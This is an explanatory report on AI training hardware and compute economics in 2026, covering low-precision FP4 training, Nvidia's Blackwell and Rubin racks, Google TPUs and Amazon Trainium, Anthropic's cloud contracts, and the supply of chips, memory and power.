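Faster text generation speeds up reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model alternates between writing answers and learning from the ones that score well.

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, since it needs only a forward pass, and training on it takes 6. Generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic, but it can take most of the time because it uses the chips much less efficiently. If the GPUs run at 40% of their peak while training and 5% while generating, generation takes 73% of the total time.

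An answer of 30,000 tokens takes seven and a half minutes at DeepSeek's theoretical limit for InfiniBand and 25 seconds at the limit for the rack. A lab can use the waiting time by generating many answers at once, but this doesn't shorten the longest answer, which may have to finish before the software can update the model. Some labs continue training while answers are still unfinished, so those answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

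A large mixture-of-experts model suits this kind of training because each token uses only a small share of the model's parameters, which reduces computation. On eight-GPU servers, the time spent sending tokens between servers could cancel much of that saving. The rack can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or more than a trillion, without sending every token across InfiniBand.

### Training in four bits

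Blackwell's tensor cores are four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. The usual FP4 layout has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so its only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.07. Scaling the group so that this weight becomes 6 turns a weight of 0.03 into 2.57, which rounds to 3 in FP4. Scaling back gives 0.035, an error of 17%. The rounding error in FP8 is at most about 6%, except for very small values.

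MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values one scaling factor, which has to be a power of two. For the block above, a factor of 128 would push the largest weight over 6, the format's highest value, so the software has to use 64. The weight becomes 4.48 and rounds to 4, and 6 goes unused. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, has blocks of only 16 values, so an outlier affects fewer neighbours. Its scaling factors are FP8 numbers, which can bring the largest value much closer to 6. A further 32-bit factor for the whole tensor keeps the block factors within FP8's range.

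A better format isn't enough by itself. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers combined it with four other measures:

- They kept about 15% of the large multiplications in BF16, mostly in the last layers, which were the most sensitive to rounding.
- Before computing the gradients for the weights, they mixed the values in each group of 16 with a random Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts them in different combinations. An outlier is then spread over the whole group. The transform is applied to both matrices in such a way that it cancels out when the tensor cores multiply them.
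- They scaled weights in square blocks of 16 × 16. The backward pass reads the weight matrix in the other direction, and with ordinary blocks the same weight could round to one value in the forward pass and another in the backward pass.
- They rounded gradients at random. A value of 2.57 becomes 3 in 57% of cases and 2 in the other 43%, so the errors average out over many gradients instead of all pushing the same way.

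Nvidia tested NVFP4, its 4-bit number format, by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 version's for most of the run, and the gap grew to about 1.5% near the end. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model, and was slightly worse at coding. In a separate comparison at 8 billion parameters, a model trained in MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as one trained in NVFP4.

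Nvidia then used NVFP4 to pre-train Nemotron 3 Super, an open mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. It trained on 25 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a large production run, but it used only half as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and less than 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. As with FP8, problems could appear later in a longer run. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models also have 4-bit weights, but OpenAI converted them to MXFP4 in post-training, mainly to make them cheap to run.

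Speed gains are again smaller than the peak figures suggest. If a share p of the training time goes to multiplications that can run four times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − 3p/4)

With p at one half, training in FP4 is 1.6 times as fast as in BF16, compared with 1.33 times for FP8, and the reference run would take 17 days in FP4. The transforms, scaling and random rounding reduce that gain somewhat. FP4 also saves little memory during training, because the optimiser still needs a precise copy of the weights.

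The GB300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks as the GB200, but its FP4 peak is 50% higher and it has about 288 GB of memory. In the June 2026 round of the MLPerf benchmark, GB300 racks trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200 racks, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026) attributes the speedup to NVFP4, the larger memory and a higher power limit. A lab training in BF16 or FP8 would see much less of it.

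### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems in Abilene, Texas, the first site of its Stargate data centre project. It later trained GPT-6 Astra there on more than 100,000 GPUs, its largest run up to that point.

A cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks and count as 250,000 H100-equivalents. The racks would draw around 170 megawatts. At 40% MFU in BF16, the cluster could do 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP a day, enough to repeat the Llama 3 405B training run in four and a half days or match Grok 4's estimated training compute in about two months.

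Astra's actual total could be far from that figure, because it depends on the length of the run, the number format and how OpenAI divided the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Pre-training normally needs all the GPUs to finish each step together. Reinforcement learning can use many separate groups of GPUs that generate answers and receive new weights only occasionally, so if one group fails, the others can keep going. More than 100,000 GPUs may therefore have worked on Astra without ever all running in step. Meta had run 98,000 H100s in step, but only in a short test.

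Still, Astra is the clearest example so far of a frontier lab using a cluster of this size for one model. OpenAI would have needed about 250,000 H100s, in more than 31,000 separate servers, to get the same peak speed. That cluster would also have had about two and a half times as many failures a day, if each H100 failed as often as each GPU OpenAI used.

### Rubin

A Rubin GPU again has two large processor dies and uses newer memory, HBM4. Nvidia sells the GPU with the Vera CPU in the Vera Rubin NVL72.

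| | Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak, dense | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 1.6 |
| FP8 peak, dense | 5,000 TFLOP/s | 17,500 TFLOP/s | 3.5 |
| FP4 peak for training, dense | 15,000 TFLOP/s | 35,000 TFLOP/s | 2.3 |
| Memory size | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 2.8 |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s | 2.0 |

SemiAnalysis likewise estimates that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in FP8 and FP4. For a lab that still trains in BF16, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast, and the reference run would take 17 days instead of 27. FP8 used to be twice as fast as BF16 but is more than four times as fast on Rubin, so labs gain much more from making low-precision training work. H100-equivalents also become more misleading, because a Rubin GPU equals nearly nine H100s in FP8 but only four in BF16.

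Production has grown quickly. Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, said on 1 December 2026 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or at least 72,000 GPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Deliveries to customers began one month after the first production rack. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

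The first public training results came from MLPerf in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) compared the speed per GPU of Vera Rubin and GB300 racks on all seven tests:

| Test | Type of model | GPUs | Rubin's gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | dense | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | dense | 72 | 1.5 |
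| FLUX.1 | image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | mixture of experts | 64 | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4 | recommendations | 128 | 1.4 |

In a training test on DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03. The test covers only a tiny part of a real training run. It used about 71 GPU-hours on Rubin, while DeepSeek spent more than 2.6 million H800 GPU-hours on V3's main run. The test measures speed well but can't show how often the new racks fail over several weeks.

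The largest model in the table gained the most and was the only one trained on more than 128 GPUs. Big multiplications keep the faster tensor cores busy, and V3's experts exchange a lot of data over NVLink, which is twice as fast on Rubin. Smaller models spend more of their time on other work. Both systems connect 72 GPUs, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a bigger NVLink domain.

Rubin also lost little efficiency as Nvidia added racks. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the training time on DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of about 97%. The losses may be much greater on larger clusters. In June, Nvidia reported a time of 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s, which was only four times as fast as a November test of 1,024 GB300s, despite using eight times as many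 GPUs. Newer software probably explains some of the speedup. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 result in November came from 10,240 GB300s, because Nvidia didn't enter a Rubin cluster of that size.

Rubin's advantage is far larger in text generation. Koparkar reports provisionally that Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as the GB300 when running Kimi K3, a large open model. In that test, 32 Rubin GPUs generated about 41,400 tokens per second across 1,024 simultaneous requests, while 48 GB300s generated 2,200 across 48.

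Reinforcement learning sped up only 1.4 times in the MLPerf test. The tenfold figure applies when every user has to receive at least about 50 tokens per second, which the GB300 could manage only by serving a few requests at a time. In reinforcement learning, no user is waiting, so the GB300 can generate many answers at once, each more slowly, and use its tensor cores better. The test also includes the training steps. The gain could be bigger for tasks with very long answers, where the slowest answer holds up the next update, but 1.4 is a better starting point than ten for estimating how much Rubin speeds up reinforcement learning.

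### The Kyber rack

Nvidia planned its next rack, Kyber, for 2027, with 144 GPUs from an improved generation called Rubin Ultra. At its March 2026 conference, Nvidia also presented the NVL576, which would use optical links to join eight racks of 72 GPUs each (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *Nvidia*, 2026).

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). The cause was the midplane, a large, many-layered circuit board in the middle of the rack, which SemiAnalysis said suppliers were struggling to manufacture. GPU trays plug into one side and switch trays into the other, at right angles, so the board replaces the bundles of cables in today's racks. SemiAnalysis estimated that connecting 144 GPUs with copper cables instead might take more than 20,000 of them, which would add over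 30% to the rack's weight and make it hard to keep the signals clean (TheStreet, 2026).

Nvidia had a fallback plan to join two of its current racks but dropped it after cloud companies objected to the "odd design and heavy operational burden", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. SemiAnalysis expects the NVL576 also to be late, or to ship only in tiny numbers.

Nvidia denied that Kyber was late and said its roadmap hadn't changed (Li, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, 2026). Later in July, Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but didn't address the Kyber reports (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). In November, when Nvidia announced its quarterly results, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, again said "our roadmap is on track." Nvidia didn't give a shipping date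 for Kyber in any of these statements. They could all be true if Rubin Ultra chips arrive in 2027 in the existing 72-GPU rack and the larger rack follows in 2028.

For most labs, that would matter less than the jump from eight GPUs to 72 did. V3's experts were spread over 64 GPUs, a group that already fits in one rack, and a Vera Rubin NVL72 has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough to train about 1.3 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each. A delay would mainly affect models several times that size. Their experts would still have to be spread over more than one rack, so part of the data exchange would run over the slower network.

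## Frontier models trained on Google and Amazon chips

Google trained PaLM and then the Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units). Its newest training system joins 9,600 TPUs with links built into the chips, while Nvidia's fastest links join 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack. Anthropic trains its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, and also uses TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

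### Eight large matrix units

An H100 multiplies matrices in 528 small tensor cores. The TPU v4, which Google used for PaLM in 2022, has eight matrix units, according to Google Cloud. Each is a systolic array, a 128 × 128 grid of cells that can each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle.

The array first loads a block of the weight matrix, one weight per cell. The entries of the token vectors then enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right every cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing entry by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above, and hands the new sum to the cell below. Finished sums come out at the bottom. The chip fetches each entry once and uses it 128 times, which saves both circuitry and power. At the TPU v4's clock speed of 1,050 MHz, the peak is:

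8 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 1.05 × 10^9 ≈ 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The TPU v4's peak BF16 throughput is 88% of the A100's. Google measured a maximum power of 192 watts for the TPU v4, less than half the A100's 400-watt limit.

Large arrays waste capacity when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into blocks of the array's size. An array 128 columns wide has to process a 130-column matrix as two blocks, which leaves nearly half of its capacity unused. Designers of large models can avoid this by choosing dimensions that are multiples of 128.

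TPUs also handle memory differently. A GPU's cache hardware controls which data stays close to the cores during the calculation, although programmers control the shared memory inside each block. On a TPU, the compiler (the program that translates the model's code for the chip) schedules most of these movements in advance. This works well for training, which repeats the same large multiplications millions of times, and helps explain why TPUs come closer to their stated peak than H100s do. It works less well for programs with irregular or changing shapes. The difference has narrowed, as Lynskey notes, because GPUs now give programmers more control over memory. The H100's unit for copying tiles is an example.

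### What a torus does well and badly

Each TPU v4 connects directly to six neighbours, two along each dimension of a three-dimensional grid. The links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, which makes the grid a torus. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, so the 4,096-chip pod doesn't need a layer of switches to direct the data.

The chips add up gradients by passing partial sums to their neighbours around a ring, which can use every link in the pod at once. Google Cloud lists 1.1 petabytes per second for this operation, or about 270 GB/s per chip. The bandwidth between one half of the pod and the other is only 24 terabytes per second, so if every chip in one half sent data to the other half, each would get about 12 GB/s.

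This second figure depends on the size of the group. In a torus with n chips along each side, a cut through the middle crosses 2n² links and leaves n³/2 chips on each side, so there are 4/n links per chip. Each link carries about 45 GB/s, so each chip in a 64-chip cube (n = 4) gets about 45 GB/s across the cut, compared with 25 GB/s from an A100's InfiniBand card. In a full pod (n = 16), the InfiniBand card is about twice as fast, if the GPU cluster has enough switches.

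A torus therefore favours tensor parallelism and data parallelism, which can both use rings of neighbours. It hampers expert parallelism over large groups, because a token's experts can be on any chip. Distance adds a delay too. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, calculate that data in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips may have to make 16 hops:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16

Google's pods use optical switches to connect cubes of 64 chips into a torus of the desired shape. The switches work like a telephone switchboard, setting up connections between cubes rather than directing individual messages. According to Lockwood, a rearrangement takes ten seconds. If a chip fails, the operators can connect a spare cube in place of the one that contains it and restart from a checkpoint.

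### PaLM without pipeline parallelism

Google trained PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens using 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods. The training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Each pod used 3,072 chips and held a full copy of the model. Within a pod, tensor parallelism split each layer across 12 chips, and data parallelism split the batch 256 ways, with the weights also divided among the chips. The pods exchanged only gradients.

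Google's engineers didn't need pipeline parallelism, so the chips never had to wait for a pipeline to fill. On GPUs, dividing the weights this widely is often too slow, as it would have been for Llama 3 405B. PaLM's largest batches had 4 million tokens, which gave each chip about 8,200 FLOP of forward arithmetic per byte of weights it fetched, the same as for Llama 3. But a TPU v4 at peak speed does only about 1,000 FLOP in the time its links take to deliver a byte:

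275 × 10^12 / (270 × 10^9) ≈ 1,000

Fetching the weights could therefore take as little as an eighth of the arithmetic time.

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM gives an MFU of 46.2%, compared with about 39% in Nvidia's earlier test of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. PaLM's figure was higher partly because of the network and partly because Google changed the model so that the two parts of each layer could run at the same time, a change ByteDance later used in MegaScale. At 46.2%, PaLM's training would take 37 days without interruptions.

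### From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4

Google trained the first Gemini models, released in December 2023, on TPU v4 and v5e chips. The Gemini Team says it trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on "a large fleet" of TPU v4s in several data centres, but doesn't give a number. As with PaLM, each pod handled its own copies of the model and exchanged gradients with the others. The team kept a few cubes in each pod free as spares and for maintenance. The v5e had 2.3 times the v4's training performance per dollar by Google's figures, but Data Center Dynamics thinks Google probably didn't yet have enough v5es to train Ultra.

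Google's reports on later models give the size of a pod but not the number of pods. Gemini 1.5 trained on multiple pods of 4,096 TPU v4s, and Gemini 2.5 on multiple pods of 8,960 TPU v5ps, so Gemini 2.5 used at least 17,920 chips. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so Google can evidently train such models on the torus even though it makes their communication harder. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the training hardware only as TPUs.

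In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i mainly for running models. A pod of 9,600 TPU 8ts has about 2 petabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 130 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as a Vera Rubin rack has memory for. Google advertises 121 exaflops (121 × 10^18 FLOP/s) for the pod, which ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) identifies as an FP4 figure. That is 110 times the TPU v4 pod's peak of 1.1 exaflops, which was measured in BF16. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, the gain in the same format is about 27-fold.

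Google kept the torus network for the 8t and doubled the bandwidth between chips. The 8i uses a different network, Boardfly, in which data crosses 1,024 chips in at most seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi recommend the 8i for post-training as well as for serving users. A lab could therefore use 8is to generate answers for reinforcement learning, the step where delays matter most, and 8ts to update the weights.

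Google replaced its general data centre network between pods with a dedicated one called Virgo, which can connect 134,000 TPU 8ts. Its software can in principle extend a training job to more than a million chips in several clusters, but Google has not reported such a run. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives 97% as a target, rather than a measured result, for the share of time the 8t spends on useful work. ByteDance measured up to 97% on a real job, but with about as many GPUs as there are chips in a single 8t pod.

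Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4, its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", by July 2026 (Google, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). It made the Gemini 4 Argon model generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). In April, Google had promised customers its 8t chip for later in the year, so Gemini 4 may have started training on the previous generation, Ironwood, although Google can use its own chips before it rents them out.

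In November, Vahdat (2026) announced two more eighth-generation chips in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. By then Google had nearly 100 TPU customers, including frontier labs, and some could install TPUs in their own data centres.

### Trainium and Claude

Google and Amazon both design their own training chips. Amazon's Trainium, like Google's TPU, has systolic arrays and software-controlled memory. Amazon joins 64 Trainium2 chips, in four servers of 16, into an "UltraServer" using NeuronLink links. A switched network connects the UltraServers.

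| | Trainium2 | TPU 8t | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak, dense | 1,300 TFLOP/s | about 6,300 TFLOP/s | 17,500 TFLOP/s |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Chips in the scale-up domain | 64 | 9,600 | 72 |
| Memory in the scale-up domain | 6.1 TB | 2,070 TB | 20.7 TB |

A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100. An UltraServer has enough memory to train a model with about 380 billion parameters, so a lab has to split a larger model across several of them.

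Amazon announced the next version, the Trainium3 UltraServer, in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that it has more than four times the computing power of its predecessor. The increase comes partly from joining up to 144 chips instead of 64, and partly from each chip being about twice as fast.

Anthropic is the main user of Trainium for frontier models. Amazon built Anthropic a group of data centres called Project Rainier, which opened in 2025 with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. These provided more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. By April 2026, Anthropic was using over a million Trainium2s to train and serve Claude. Anthropic also influences the chip's design. Amazon says the two companies' engineers are in contact almost daily and use what they learn from training Claude to plan later Trainium chips.

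The largest Rainier site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has been the world's largest AI data centre several times. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, which would take about a million Trainium2s. At 40% MFU in BF16, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a day, slightly more than the total training compute reported for GPT-4. The site's planned capacity for 2028 is 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

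Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company might use the whole site to build a single system, according to *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*. But Semafor reported in October 2025 that most Rainier chips were running finished models for customers. Anthropic trained on a portion of them in the evenings and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more capacity. As with Colossus 1, we can't infer the size of a training run from the number of chips.

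The balance may have changed since then. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. But that total covers all its chips, and research includes experiments and generating text for reinforcement learning as well as large training runs.

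### Anthropic's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs

Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training provider, but its minimum spending commitment to Google is larger. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum at about $121 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, with a further $45 billion or so for Microsoft. The Google arrangement reportedly includes up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of power (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Inter Capital also lists about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Broadcom between 2027 and 2031.

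Anthropic rents Colossus 1, the Nvidia GPU cluster where xAI trained its Grok models. The contract with SpaceX covers more than 220,000 GPUs and costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (PitchBook, 2026). Forkast reports that Anthropic's compute sources also include AMD GPUs and a $10 billion deal for Nvidia Vera Rubin systems in Norway.

Using several kinds of chip gives Anthropic more bargaining power and protects it if one supplier falls behind. It also means more engineering work. A trained model's weights are numbers that a lab can copy to any chip with enough memory, but the programs that use them are harder to move. Engineers have to rewrite the most heavily used calculations for the new chip, choose a new way to divide the model, and check that different rounding doesn't make training unstable. Even when a lab moves between two Nvidia generations, its software can take years to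 make full use of the new chip, as the wait for FlashAttention-3 showed.

PitchBook estimates that an emergency move off Colossus would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or two and a half to four months' rent. Adapting Claude's software to another chip is only part of that cost, which also includes spare capacity and slower service. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

### Are TPUs and Trainium cheaper?

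Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, claims "significantly lower cost" for Trainium but gives no figure. Google says the 8t does up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as its own earlier chip, Ironwood. Neither claim is a measured comparison with Nvidia.

Anthropic's contracts don't settle the matter either. Its agreement with Amazon is for more than $100 billion over ten years and up to 5 gigawatts, or about $2 billion per gigawatt a year if all the capacity were available throughout. Its SpaceX contract for Colossus costs $15 billion a year, which would be $50 billion per gigawatt, or 25 times as much, if the contract covered only the 300 megawatts PitchBook gives. Chip prices can't explain such a large gap. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Amazon will add its capacity in stages, Anthropic may spend more than the minimum, and the SpaceX contract also covers a second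 cluster.

Using Google's or Amazon's chips should still save some money, because the two companies don't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin on chips they design themselves and can pass part of the difference on to customers. But they have to recover the cost of designing the chips and writing the software, so designing their own chips makes sense only if they use them in very large numbers.

### Software, supply and Nvidia's lead

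Nvidia's lead over other GPU makers no longer comes from raw speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared each company's best datacenter GPU from each year. In 2017, Nvidia's was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic. By 2025, AMD's MI355X was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300, with similar memory. Intel's best GPU roughly matched the H100 in 2023, but its next one fell far behind.

Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that this hasn't been enough to shift the market. They attribute much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, which they consider more efficient and more widely supported than AMD's and Intel's equivalents. But they compare only the peak speeds of single chips, which leaves out an advantage of Nvidia's hardware design for large mixture-of-experts models. In 2025 Nvidia was selling racks that joined 72 GPUs, while AMD's servers joined eight MI355Xs.

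CUDA matters less to the largest labs. Google has trained frontier models without it for years, and Anthropic can afford engineers for each type of chip, though a smaller company may not be able to. Google is trying to make switching easier by supporting PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, directly on TPUs, but this support was still in preview in April 2026. TPU software also has fewer outside users to test it. In 2026, Kishnani, Goel and colleagues could still present the first end-to-end demonstration of fine-tuning and serving Gemma 4 31B, Google's own open model, on TPUs, according to PulseAugur.

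Supply is at least as important. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s. At its December rate of 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, Nvidia would ship about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a quarter, and it also sells Blackwell systems. Anthropic is willing to pay a direct competitor $1.25 billion a month for Nvidia GPUs despite its huge orders for TPUs and Trainiums, which suggests that it buys whatever it can get soon enough. Labs can't escape a shortage just by switching to another chip designer, because Google's and Amazon's chips, like Nvidia's, need high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and the newest manufacturing processes.

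## Supply, cost and who can pay in 2026

Because Nvidia, Google and Amazon share suppliers, the labs compete for one world supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because data centres need time to install what they buy: about 16 million if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

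### The stock and the largest sites

According to Epoch AI, the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Nvidia made more than 60% of it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter.

The owners aren't always the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta use many of theirs for cloud customers and for choosing which posts and adverts to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each frontier lab had for its own research, training and services in December 2025:

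| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, less than two-fifths of the 16 million that were probably running. The leading labs can therefore grow faster than chip production for a few years by taking a larger share of the chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry.

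Training runs that keep all their chips synchronized are easiest to do at one site, so the size of the largest sites matters too. The table lists some of the sites that have set size records since Colossus 1 opened. IT power is the most power the computing hardware can draw, and a whole site needs 20 to 50% more for cooling and other equipment.

| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
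|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 398 MW |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 321 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 910 MW |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

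The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled every ten months. That is 3.3 times as much computing capacity each year for 2.3 times as much power. Capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt each year.

The order of the top sites is less certain than the trend. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Colossus 2 has only 1.2 times the estimated power of New Carlisle, which still ranked first in early November.

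Companies plan much larger sites. Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 MW of IT power that spring. Such plans can slip. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to have a million H100-equivalents by October and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 990,000 by mid-November. In late November, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 770,000, and Cedar Rapids wasn't among the five largest sites. OpenAI's site in Abilene reached a million in November, as expected.

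Announcements of chip purchases need even more caution. In July, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 1.66 million GPUs announced for systems such as the GB200, 309,000 being installed and 100,000 in use. The figure for GPUs in use must be too low, because Abilene's estimated capacity in May would already have required about 200,000 of them. But most of the announced chips clearly weren't in use yet.

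### Memory, wafers and packaging

Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, so a 72-GPU rack needs 576. Park calculates that Nvidia needs 576,000 stacks a month at its current rate of 1,000 racks a month. SK Hynix used to supply most of Nvidia's HBM, but Samsung began selling HBM4 in volume for Rubin in early 2026.

*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the views of Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, describes an "enormous incoming memory crunch" that is worse than the shortages of processors or power. The investment bank Jefferies also sees a shortage, and says the three companies that make most of the memory chips in HBM have unprecedented power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

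Rubin has become Nvidia's fastest launch despite the shortage, so memory makers can evidently deliver at least half a million HBM4 stacks a month. Memory also limits training less than it limits running finished models. A Rubin GPU has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 but does nearly nine times as much FP8 arithmetic, so a given amount of memory now comes with about two and a half times as much computing power for training.

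Patel expects processor wafers to be the other main limit until 2030. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, but if their orders double each year, they will need nearly half of it by 2027. TSMC would have to turn away makers of phone and PC chips or build new plants, which takes years.

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in 2023. It no longer is, but it could hold back production again if TSMC stopped expanding packaging capacity, because AI chips still take almost all of it.

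### Power

Others think electricity is the tightest limit. In a teaching model from Stanford, energy is the bottleneck because energy capacity grows by 15% a year and chip production by 45%. But AI companies have increased their power supply much faster than 15% a year. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Data centres can take a larger share of the existing supply, and their owners can install generators.

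Patel argues that power won't be a problem in the United States, which he thinks can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. Spending by cloud companies gives a rough check on this. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their investment in 2026 at $777 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for the computing hardware:

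777 / 44 ≈ 18 gigawatts

With cooling and other equipment, that would take 21 to 26 gigawatts, slightly more than Patel's figure. Some of the money goes to other countries and to things other than AI, so actual demand is lower. Still, even on his optimistic estimate, power is close to being a limit.

Suitable sites are also scarce. The projects Epoch AI followed took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. A developer that already has a grid connection and permits can save much of that time, which is one reason Anthropic is using several developers at once.

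### Is money the tightest limit?

The Information calls capital, not chips, the primary bottleneck, in its introduction to a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies have to borrow heavily to buy GPUs, so a shortage of capital affects them sooner than it affects Google or Microsoft.

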